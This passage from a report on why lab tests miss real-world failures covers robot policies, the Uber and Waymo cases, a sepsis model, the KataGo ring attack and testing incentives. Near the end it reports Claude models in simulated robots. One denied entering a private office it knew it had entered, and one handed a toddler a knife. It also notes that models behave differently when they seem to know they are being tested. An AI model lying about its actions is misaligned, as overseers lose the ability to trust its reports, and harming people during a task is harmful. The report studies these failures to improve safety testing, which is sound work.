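The policies that did best without preparation were often not the best after fine-tuning. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the open comparisons and first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second to last. On the YAM, π0.5 rose from fourth to first. Of the ten possible pairs of VLAs, four kept their order on the SO-101, three on the Franka arm and six on the YAM. If the two rankings were unrelated, about five pairs would keep their order on each robot.

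Nguyen and colleagues warn that the two tests differed in their tasks, starting versions of the models and measures, so the reversals don't prove that adapting to new tasks and coping with unfamiliar rooms are separate abilities. The reversals are still a reason for buyers to be careful about using one kind of score to predict the other. π0.5 succeeded in 84% of its Franka trials after training on demonstrations from the same office, but that result is little help in predicting how it would do in a food court on a task it hadn't been prepared for.

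### No completed humanoid task

In real homes in Malaysia, the humanoid had to put a plate in a rack, carry a box to a table, fold a towel, load a washing machine and hang up keys. None of the five policies completed any of these tasks in any trial.

Unfamiliar rooms can't be the main reason for these failures, because the demonstrations came from the same places. The policies had not learned the tasks well enough to do them even in normal conditions, so the failures are poor evidence of brittleness.

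The progress scores also slightly overstate the humanoid's performance. Putting the plate in the rack had five steps, and the first was walking forward, so a robot that did nothing else useful still scored 20%.

Progress scores were more informative when policies got close to success. When closing a laptop with the Franka arm, MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly closed in 24 of 25 trials but closed it fully in only seven. G0.5 began to lower the lid every time but failed to get it halfway in 24 trials. Both policies mostly failed, but a developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

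### Reproducible conditions and varied ones

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach to real-world testing. Besides the simulated tasks later used in the mirror tests, it has 18 real tasks on three types of two-armed robot. A frame holds the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions. Before each trial, the operator sees an image of the required layout overlaid on the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Each policy gets ten trials per task, and three people score each recording without knowing which policy it shows.

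Keeping the lights and cameras fixed lets testers repeat a test months later and attribute a change in the score to the policy with some confidence, apart from chance variation. But such a test won't reveal that a policy fails in dim light or after someone moves a camera. Chen and colleagues vary the lighting, background and clutter in simulation, within ranges they chose. They also check submitted policies on hidden layouts, because developers may tune their policies to layouts they know.

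RoboColosseum's operators could encounter conditions that nobody had chosen to study, but it is hard to tell from their results which condition caused a failure. If a policy does well in offices and badly in food courts, the cause could be any of the ways the food courts may differ, such as dimmer light, higher tables, shinier trays or more people. Ten conditions, each present or absent, can occur in 1,024 combinations. Nguyen and colleagues had an average of 46 comparisons per site, each with its own task, so they could cover only a small part of such a range.

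Testing two policies in the same scene prevents an easy room from making one look better than the other, but it also means both face the same difficulties. If neither can handle a shiny tray, the comparison ends in a tie and the ranking doesn't show the failure. A developer has to look at the recordings and comments to find a weakness that all the policies share.

Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes it difficult to vary one condition at a time, and recommend using it alongside smaller, controlled tests. The Pennsylvania researchers improvised most of their tasks, but they also kept one task the same and covered each camera in turn to learn how much the policy relied on it. A similar test for the food court could change only the lighting, by returning with a lamp, or keep the same tray and change the surroundings, by taking it to the office.

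Evaluators who choose their own tasks tend to pick tasks that interest them or that use whatever objects are on the table, so the policy's average success rate on those tasks may be a poor predictor of its success in any particular building.

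## Driverless cars in situations their developers had not prepared for

RoboColosseum's operators could stop a robot that behaved dangerously. Driverless cars on public roads face a similar variety of situations their developers didn't plan for, often with nobody on board to intervene.

Failures in driverless cars are also harder to diagnose, because a car usually combines several components, while most of the robot arms above ran on a single learned policy. Perception software finds and classifies the objects around the car, prediction software estimates where they will go, and planning software chooses the car's path. Developers train some of these components on data and write others by hand as rules. Some cars can also ask a person in a remote office for help. A car may therefore fail because a learned component is brittle, because the remote helper gives a wrong answer, or because a rule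 omits a case, which more training data may not fix.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph while an operator in the driver's seat supervised. The road was dry and had street lighting.

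*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
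|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
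| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s² each second. From 44 mph, or 19.7 m/s, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds and about 25 metres to reach full braking, then another 16 metres to stop. At that speed, it covered 41 metres in just over two seconds. If the system had predicted the collision at any time in the first three seconds after detecting her, the car could have stopped within its braking limits.

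It failed to do so because of how it predicted paths. Each time the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Working out speed and direction takes at least two positions, so after every change the system treated the woman as a new object that was standing still. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the system combined that history with a typical goal for that type of object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as static.

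The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk and states that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the system assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could use a person's measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

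At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be fully in the car's lane, and steering around her was no longer possible. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The operator got no warning during that second. When it ended, the system could not prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car had already begun to slow for a planned right turn, and it hit her at about 39 mph.

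The operator looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators contributed to the crash.

The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system active. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic because Volvo was testing its own system and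 assumed ideal sensors.

NTSB's technical description does not identify which components Uber had trained on data. The classifier was probably one of them, because learned classifiers were already standard for this work. Its unstable output looks like brittleness, since people pushing bicycles across a dark road were probably rare in any training data. But the rules that discarded an object's history, treated unknown objects as static and delayed emergency braking were design decisions. The same unstable classifications might have done no harm under different rules. After the crash, Uber made two changes that did not require a better classifier. The system would now keep an object's history when its classification changed, and it would brake as hard as its limits allowed even if a collision was unavoidable.

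### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

The case that first drew attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car came out of a side street, turned across the front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and continued past the bus's stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists media reports as the reason for the investigation.

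The Atlanta case led the Austin Independent School District to check video from its bus cameras. Travis Pickford of the district's police force told FOX 7 Austin that its bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). By 20 November, the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

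According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's monitoring also detected a case of a car passing a school bus on 22 September, and in October its engineers investigated a rise in such cases.

They traced it to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the road.

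One component of the car's software began to supply different predictions, and an older component responded to them badly. The buses and the law had not changed. Waymo's recall report does not specify whether either component was learned. Prediction software usually is, but the priority-vehicle features may well have been hand-written rules. Either way, the explanation has little in common with the one for the robot arm that reached for the wrong height. The car had stopped, so it had evidently responded to the bus, but its software gave more weight to keeping out of the way than to staying stopped.

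### Violations after the software change

Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update stopped the software from putting the priority-vehicle features ahead of waiting for a school bus, and changed the cars' behaviour around buses in other ways. The school district complained that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo had reassured it about the updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, because the rollout had only just begun.

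The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about four hours each morning and afternoon, when school buses were running. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally recorded the November update and included no further fix.

Violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more in about eight weeks, or 0.6 a week, down from 1.5. School holidays probably took up three of those weeks, so the rate while school was in session may have fallen only to about one a week. With so few cases, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

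At least one of the later violations had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent a remote assistant a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth car had passed, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by a car behind it.

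A person gave the wrong answer, but the software had needed to ask, and the system let one mistaken reply override a correct stop. The November update, as Waymo described it, addressed a conflict between two features and would not have prevented this, so the same kind of violation could have more than one cause. Waymo's recall report links 12 citations to the defect it describes, fewer than the 19 violations the district had counted by then. Some of the other violations may also have had different causes, or may not have led to a citation by the time of the recall.

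Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. A majority could have come after that date even if incidents had become much rarer, because the query opened almost a year after the update, while only about two months had passed between the faulty release's broad deployment and the end of the update's rollout. Outsiders can't calculate the rates because NHTSA kept its total confidential, as Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School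 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

A recall query is a stage of an investigation, not a finding that the fix failed. The NTSB opened a separate investigation of the Austin cases in January 2026 and has so far produced only preliminary facts. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Regulators have established that cars kept passing buses after the update but have not published a conclusion about why.

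### Unlit traffic lights and closed lanes

When a major power failure in San Francisco switched off traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson (2026) attribute this to confusion over the unlit signals. The article *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. These figures need better confirmation, because the same article misdescribes the question that the remote assistant answered in January.

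It is also unclear which part of the system failed. The software may have failed to recognise an unlit signal, which could be brittleness in a learned component, or it may have recognised the signal and followed a rule to wait for a remote assistant. Such a rule could work well for one broken traffic light but fail when a whole district loses power, because many cars would need help at once. Repeated tests of one car at one unlit junction would not reveal that problem.

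Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One addresses the risk of cars entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive in them. California had already barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and the company had stopped using freeways throughout the US while it worked on a remedy. The other recall concerns junctions where a police officer directs traffic. In the collision that led to it, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

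### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars are much safer than human drivers. When it announced the school-bus recall, it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%, as Bloomberg reported in *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

Waymo, which has an interest in the result, publishes comparisons that count crashes per million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. The human benchmark comes mainly from police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, adjusted for unreported injury crashes. The result depends on that adjustment and on how well the benchmark matches the roads and times of day Waymo drives. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober person in a new car would be smaller.

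It has some outside support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile in four cities, including Austin, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*. Errors in the human benchmark would have to be very large to erase a twelvefold advantage.

Waymo also claims to do better than people around school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that none of the violations had involved a collision (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). He also cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. People do break this law often, as five of them did around the Waymo car on East Oltorf Street, but human drivers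 also vastly outnumber Waymo's cars. These totals don't allow a fair comparison, which would require the share of stopped buses that each group passes illegally.

The 24 passes without a collision also do not show that passing a bus was safe. If each pass independently had a 12% chance of hitting someone, there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 24 passes. The true risk is surely far lower, but 24 passes are too few to show that.

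### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo's crash record and its school-bus record can both be accurate because success in use is an average weighted by how often each situation occurs. Stopped school buses make up a tiny share of driving, so even a high failure rate there hardly affects the average.

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and meets a stopped school bus every 5,000 miles, or 20,000 times in all. If the cars illegally pass 1% of the buses, they commit 200 violations. If one violation in 1,000 ends with a car hitting a child, the expected number of such collisions is 0.2, and the chance of none is 82%. If a software change made the cars ten times as likely to pass a bus, the expected number would rise to only two. The crash rate over all 100 million miles would barely change, although parents in one city might see a violation every week.

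Crash rates also leave out failures that don't end in a crash, such as a stationary driverless car blocking an ambulance in San Francisco.

A fleet also tends to repeat its mistakes because its cars run the same software. In Austin, 64 of the 83 parking citations that Digital Trends describes were for tow-away zones. Human drivers make many different mistakes, and a driver who pays a fine may be more careful next time. A software fault can recur in every car in the same situation until the company fixes it, though the fix then reaches every car too.

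### What miles driven can show

A driverless fleet's crash record over many miles is good evidence about events that happen often. Suppose the fleet had 8 pedestrian-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. The 95% confidence interval for the fleet's expected number runs from about 3.5 to 16, far below 100, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

A fleet's driving record is weaker evidence about rare events than about common ones. If a fleet drives n miles without a given type of event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of that event is about 3/n, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. On US roads, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles. A fleet that drove 100 million miles without a death could still have a true rate of up to three deaths per 100 million miles, which is worse than the human average. It would need to drive about 250 million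 miles without a death to rule out a rate worse than that average at the same confidence level.

Extensive testing can also include very few examples of the situation that matters. Before the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Those trips may not have included anyone pushing a bicycle across the road in front of a car. Operators were also in the cars to intervene, so an uneventful trip did not prove that the software could have completed it without them.

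Each mile also tests only the version of the software that the car was running. Waymo's priority-vehicle features were in place before the release of 20 August 2025, and according to the company they had not caused this behaviour until then. Miles driven safely around school buses with earlier releases could not reveal a fault that the new release introduced.

Counting encounters with the situation itself is much more informative. To show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo reports thousands of school-bus encounters a week, although not every bus will have had its stop arm out. The company could therefore use its records to test each new release within weeks, if it detects violations as reliably as the cameras on Austin's buses do.

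## Why outside testers find failures that developers miss

In Austin, the school district used cameras on its buses to count 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles in one autumn, although Waymo had its own logs and engineers. Outsiders could have an advantage in a case like this because they test in conditions that the developer never set up, may know how similar systems have failed, and don't share the assumptions behind the design. They also often gain from finding a failure, while the developer gains from releasing a product.

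These explanations lead to different predictions. If test conditions matter most, developers who tested in the same places as outsiders would find the same failures. If knowledge matters, outsiders who lack it should do no better than developers. If shared assumptions are the problem, the right questions should help developers find the failures themselves. If incentives matter, the same people should find different failures when their pay changes. The evidence for each explanation is indirect because the best-known studies don't give an inside team and an outside team the same system and the same time to test it.

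### Testing in more places

Suppose a robot fails in 5% of trials at outside sites, always because of a shiny table. The chance of seeing the failure at least once in 60 independent trials is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954, or about 95%.

A developer whose laboratory has only matt tables will never see it, whether the team runs 60 trials or 60,000.

Repeated trials at the same site are not independent. Suppose that one site in 20 has shiny tables and the robot fails every time there. Sixty trials at 60 different sites have a 95% chance of revealing the failure, but 20 trials at each of three sites have only a 14% chance, because the failure appears only if at least one of the three has shiny tables. With RoboColosseum's 124 sites, the chance would be 99.8% if the sites were a random sample.

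Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured how much the choice of situations affects a search for blind spots. They trained agents on two simple games, then changed the games in ways the agents couldn't perceive. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the altered version, the agent lost 100 points if it stood directly under a bad fruit, but its input didn't distinguish good fruit from bad. A supervisor program trained on the altered game labelled the agent's choices as acceptable or unacceptable, and a classifier learned from these labels to predict where else the agent would go wrong.

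The table gives the classifier's F1 score in situations the supervisor had not labelled. This score combines the share of blind spots found with the share of warnings that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The supervisor in these tests objected only to seriously bad actions.

| Where the labels came from | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Situations chosen at random | 0.70 |
| The agent's own play, with the supervisor correcting it | 0.52 |
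| The supervisor's demonstrations | 0.15 |

The demonstrations were the worst guide to the agent's behavior because the supervisor played well. It moved away from bad fruit early, so it never showed what the agent would do directly beneath it. Similarly, the person who drove the kart around Star Track stayed away from the edge, so those demonstrations didn't show what the agent would do there.

In the other game, based on Flappy Bird, the agent could ask the supervisor what to do whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot. Without help, the agent scored −316. With a classifier trained on corrections, it asked for help 14% of the time and scored −125. With a classifier trained on demonstrations, it asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than with no help.

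No people took part, and the "real world" was another version of each game, so this isn't direct evidence about outside testers. But a developer who knows how to place a cup so that the robot can grasp it may avoid the robot's weak spots in much the same way, while a stranger without that knowledge may put the cup where the robot can't grasp it.

### A sepsis model in someone else's hospital

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They checked its scores against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

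The usual measure for such a model is the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, less than double the rate among all stays.

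Different patients may explain part of the gap between the two sets of figures. The rest probably came from how Epic had defined the problem. Its model used antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found an AUC of 0.62 when they used scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. The AUC fell to about 0.5 when they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore came from a shortcut, which was to pick up on what doctors already suspected.

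Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 the news site STAT reported, based on company documents, that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic had brought its definition of when sepsis begins closer to the accepted one, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Training on local patients deals with differences between hospitals, while the other two changes deal with assumptions that would have misled Epic in any hospital.

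The Michigan researchers didn't need Epic's code or training data. They had the scores and, from their own records, what happened to the patients.

### Questions the builders had not asked

Developers fail to notice some of their own assumptions. Fetch Robotics once tested warehouse robots in a simulation in which workers always walked to the nearest robot. According to Understanding Robots, real workers did not, and this slight mismatch greatly affected the performance of the company's algorithms. More simulated trials would have repeated the error, because the engineers had built the same assumption about workers into every one.

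If assumptions are the obstacle, a good list of questions might do the work of an outsider. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a method called CheckList for testing language software. The tester fills in a grid. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or people's names, and the columns are three kinds of test:

- a minimum functionality test, which is a set of simple cases with known answers;
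- an invariance test, which makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another;
- a directional test, which makes a change that should move the answer a known way. Adding an insult to a review shouldn't make it more positive.

Templates then turn each idea into hundreds of sentences.

Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The team had already tested the model on public benchmarks and on its own collections of difficult cases, such as negation and emojis, and had received customer complaints. During the session, the team came up with about 30 tests and ran about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, including some in negation, which they thought they were already covering.

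These insiders found the bugs in their own product, using a grid that came from outside.

In a second experiment with a similar result, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people from industry and universities about two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked without help found an average of 2.2 bugs of at least moderate severity. Those who had the list of abilities and test types found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. None of the participants had built the model, so the first group's lower average suggests that being an outsider is not enough. Most of the improvement came from the list. The groups were small, but the gap between 2.2 and 5.5 is large compared with the variation within them.

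Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, automated such questioning for robots. A simple chatbot went through a robot's planning model, listed the conditions assumed before each action and expected after it, and asked about possible gaps. ChatGPT proposed additions to the model, and one of the researchers chose among them. The researchers tested the resulting models on 200 planning tasks in a scenario with a team of science robots on Mars. The models improved for about six rounds of questions and then levelled off. No outsider took part, so the experiment can't show what one would have added. The results suggest that a fixed set of questions eventually stops revealing new gaps, and CheckList's grid presumably has the same limit.

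### How one failure leads to others

KataGo is a free Go program that learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program against a frozen copy of KataGo and rewarded the new program only for winning. They used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it.

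To win, the attacker makes a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones now form a ring, which the attacker slowly surrounds from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it's too late to save it. Such large rings rarely come up in games between good players, so self-play had given KataGo little practice with them. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

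Developers usually test a new version of a Go program by playing it against earlier versions and other strong programs. This measures progress well, but it is nearly useless for finding this weakness, because earlier versions share it and strong programs don't play in the way that exposes it.

The researchers also had experience to draw on. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues had shown in *Adversarial Policies* (2020) that simulated robots trained to kick a ball past a goalkeeper or run past a blocker could lose to opponents that did little more than fall over in strange positions. The robots had trained against competent opponents and played much worse against these. That result was a reason to think that a superhuman Go program might lose to a bad player. Once people knew about the ring, they also used it to beat other leading Go programs built by different teams.

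This is good evidence that knowledge of past failures helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of effort. Wang, Gleave and colleagues also ran a large automated search solely for ways to beat KataGo. They could do this because KataGo's network is public, so their program could use it to predict KataGo's replies during the search.

Repairs have only partly worked. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against three defences. The new attackers won 91% of games against the KataGo network trained on ring positions, 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program with a different type of network. Most of the new attacks were variations on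 the ring. Without this new search for failures, the repairs to KataGo would have looked complete. Goel and colleagues didn't report a similar search for their repaired plug-insertion policy.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost changed testers' pay and looked at what the testers found. The testers were checking a classifier that flags web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them.

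Random sampling is a poor way to find the hate speech that a classifier misses. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the pages with hate speech and 5% of those without. In a random sample of 20,000 pages, about 20 will contain hate speech, and the classifier will miss about one of them. To find it, someone has to read all 20,000 pages, including about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flagged. Reading only the pages with the lowest classifier confidence is quicker, but it can't reveal errors made with high confidence.

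Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Mechanical Turk to submit pages that would fool the classifier. They had to revise the rules several times. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether a page had succeeded. Once they got instant feedback, they submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easy to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set separate tasks for finding harmless pages that the classifier flagged and harmful pages that it missed, and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A page misjudged with full confidence earned 50 cents, and one misjudged with low confidence earned much less.

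With these rules, 27% of the pages that workers submitted exposed an error in the hate-speech classifier, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence levels. For a second classifier, which detects adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. In about a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had called an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. In most of the errors from the random sample, the classifier was only narrowly wrong. The errors that workers found also seemed to fall into coherent groups, which suggests that the classifiers misjudged whole kinds of pages.

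The changes between versions are the best evidence that incentives matter, because the workers came from the same website throughout and found whatever the rules paid them to find. The comparison with random sampling is weaker evidence. One group searched the whole web for pages while the other judged pages it was given, so freedom to search may have mattered as much as the bonus. Attenberg and colleagues compared their workers with a sampling procedure, so the result doesn't show how a motivated team inside the company would have done.

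Software can do some of this searching. The method in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) divides a classifier's inputs into groups, checks a few from each, and then checks more from the groups where it finds inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. It works without information about how the classifier works or what data it was trained on. A developer could run it as easily as an outsider, if someone supplies inputs from the setting where people use the classifier.

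### The case for the developer's own testers

Developers have access to software and data that outsiders lack. The Austin school district could count Waymo's violations, but only Waymo's engineers could look for the cause in its software. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash only because it had the data from Uber's car.

A developer can also compare its test results with what happens in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misbehaviour during training and in real use, as well as in fixed tests. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so an outside group with access only to the tests would have judged these models to be worse than they were. The tests were still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better tended to behave better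 in real use.

Outside findings may also be unrepresentative. The ring matters little to someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games. Neither the attack on KataGo nor the search for CrashShapes shows how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. Outsiders can make mistakes too, and the developer may have good reasons for a choice that looks careless from outside.

The hardest objection to answer is that failures found by outsiders are more likely to be published. If twenty groups test a robot and one finds a serious failure, that group writes the paper. Developers usually record the failures they find before release in an internal list, then fix them in a software update. Anyone who judges by published cases will conclude that outsiders find nearly all failures, even if developers find nine in ten.

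A fair comparison would need both lists. Ecologists have a method for a similar problem, estimating how many fish are in a lake from two catches, and it carries over. Suppose a developer knows of 40 conditions that cause failure. An outside team, working without that list, finds 15, of which 10 are on it. The developer had therefore found about 10/15, or two thirds, of a sample of the failures. If that holds for all of them, the total is about

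40 × 15 / 10 = 60.

The two teams have found 45 failures between them, so about 15 remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both teams tend to find the easy failures, their findings overlap more than they would by chance, and more than 15 remain. Even a rough estimate would be more informative than another anecdote, but developers rarely show outsiders a list of the failures they have found.

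### Claude at the controls of a simulated robot

Developers sometimes look for gaps in their own tests and publish what they find. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios and published the study, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, on Anthropic's own research blog in December 2026.

The models nearly always responded safely and honestly when they read a description of a situation. They did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation, often because they failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

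A written description picks out the relevant details for the model. When the text says that a toddler is asking for a knife, the danger is obvious, but a model that gets a stream of camera images has to notice the toddler first. Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that text tests, which were the nominal conditions here, can substantially overestimate how safe a model will be in a robot. They designed the scenarios to provoke failures and warn that the figures don't reflect real-world rates.

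The two lead researchers did the work on Anthropic's fellowship programme, and their two co-authors are Anthropic employees. This is a fair example of a developer finding its own gap, although fellows may bring some of an outsider's habits. Special access probably contributed little to the finding, because anyone can use these models.

Other groups had been testing general models in robots for months. Robocurve, a company that builds independent robot benchmarks, published its RoboHarm test on 18 September. It had each model control real robot arms and told it to do five dangerous things, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster or stabbing a baby doll, 20 times each. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 of the doll trials and none of the other 80. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused on safety grounds in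 only two of its 100 trials.

RoboHarm shows how much the findings of an outside test can depend on its design. The doll instruction was the only one that named a violent act, and the doll was the only human-like target, so the results don't show whether the wording or the target made Claude refuse. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that each instruction had only one wording. The third system in the test, MolmoAct2, never refused, but it has no way to refuse in words and completed only six of its 100 trials. Robocurve did publish logs and video of all 300 trials, including 25 that ended because an arm overheated, so anyone can check the scoring.

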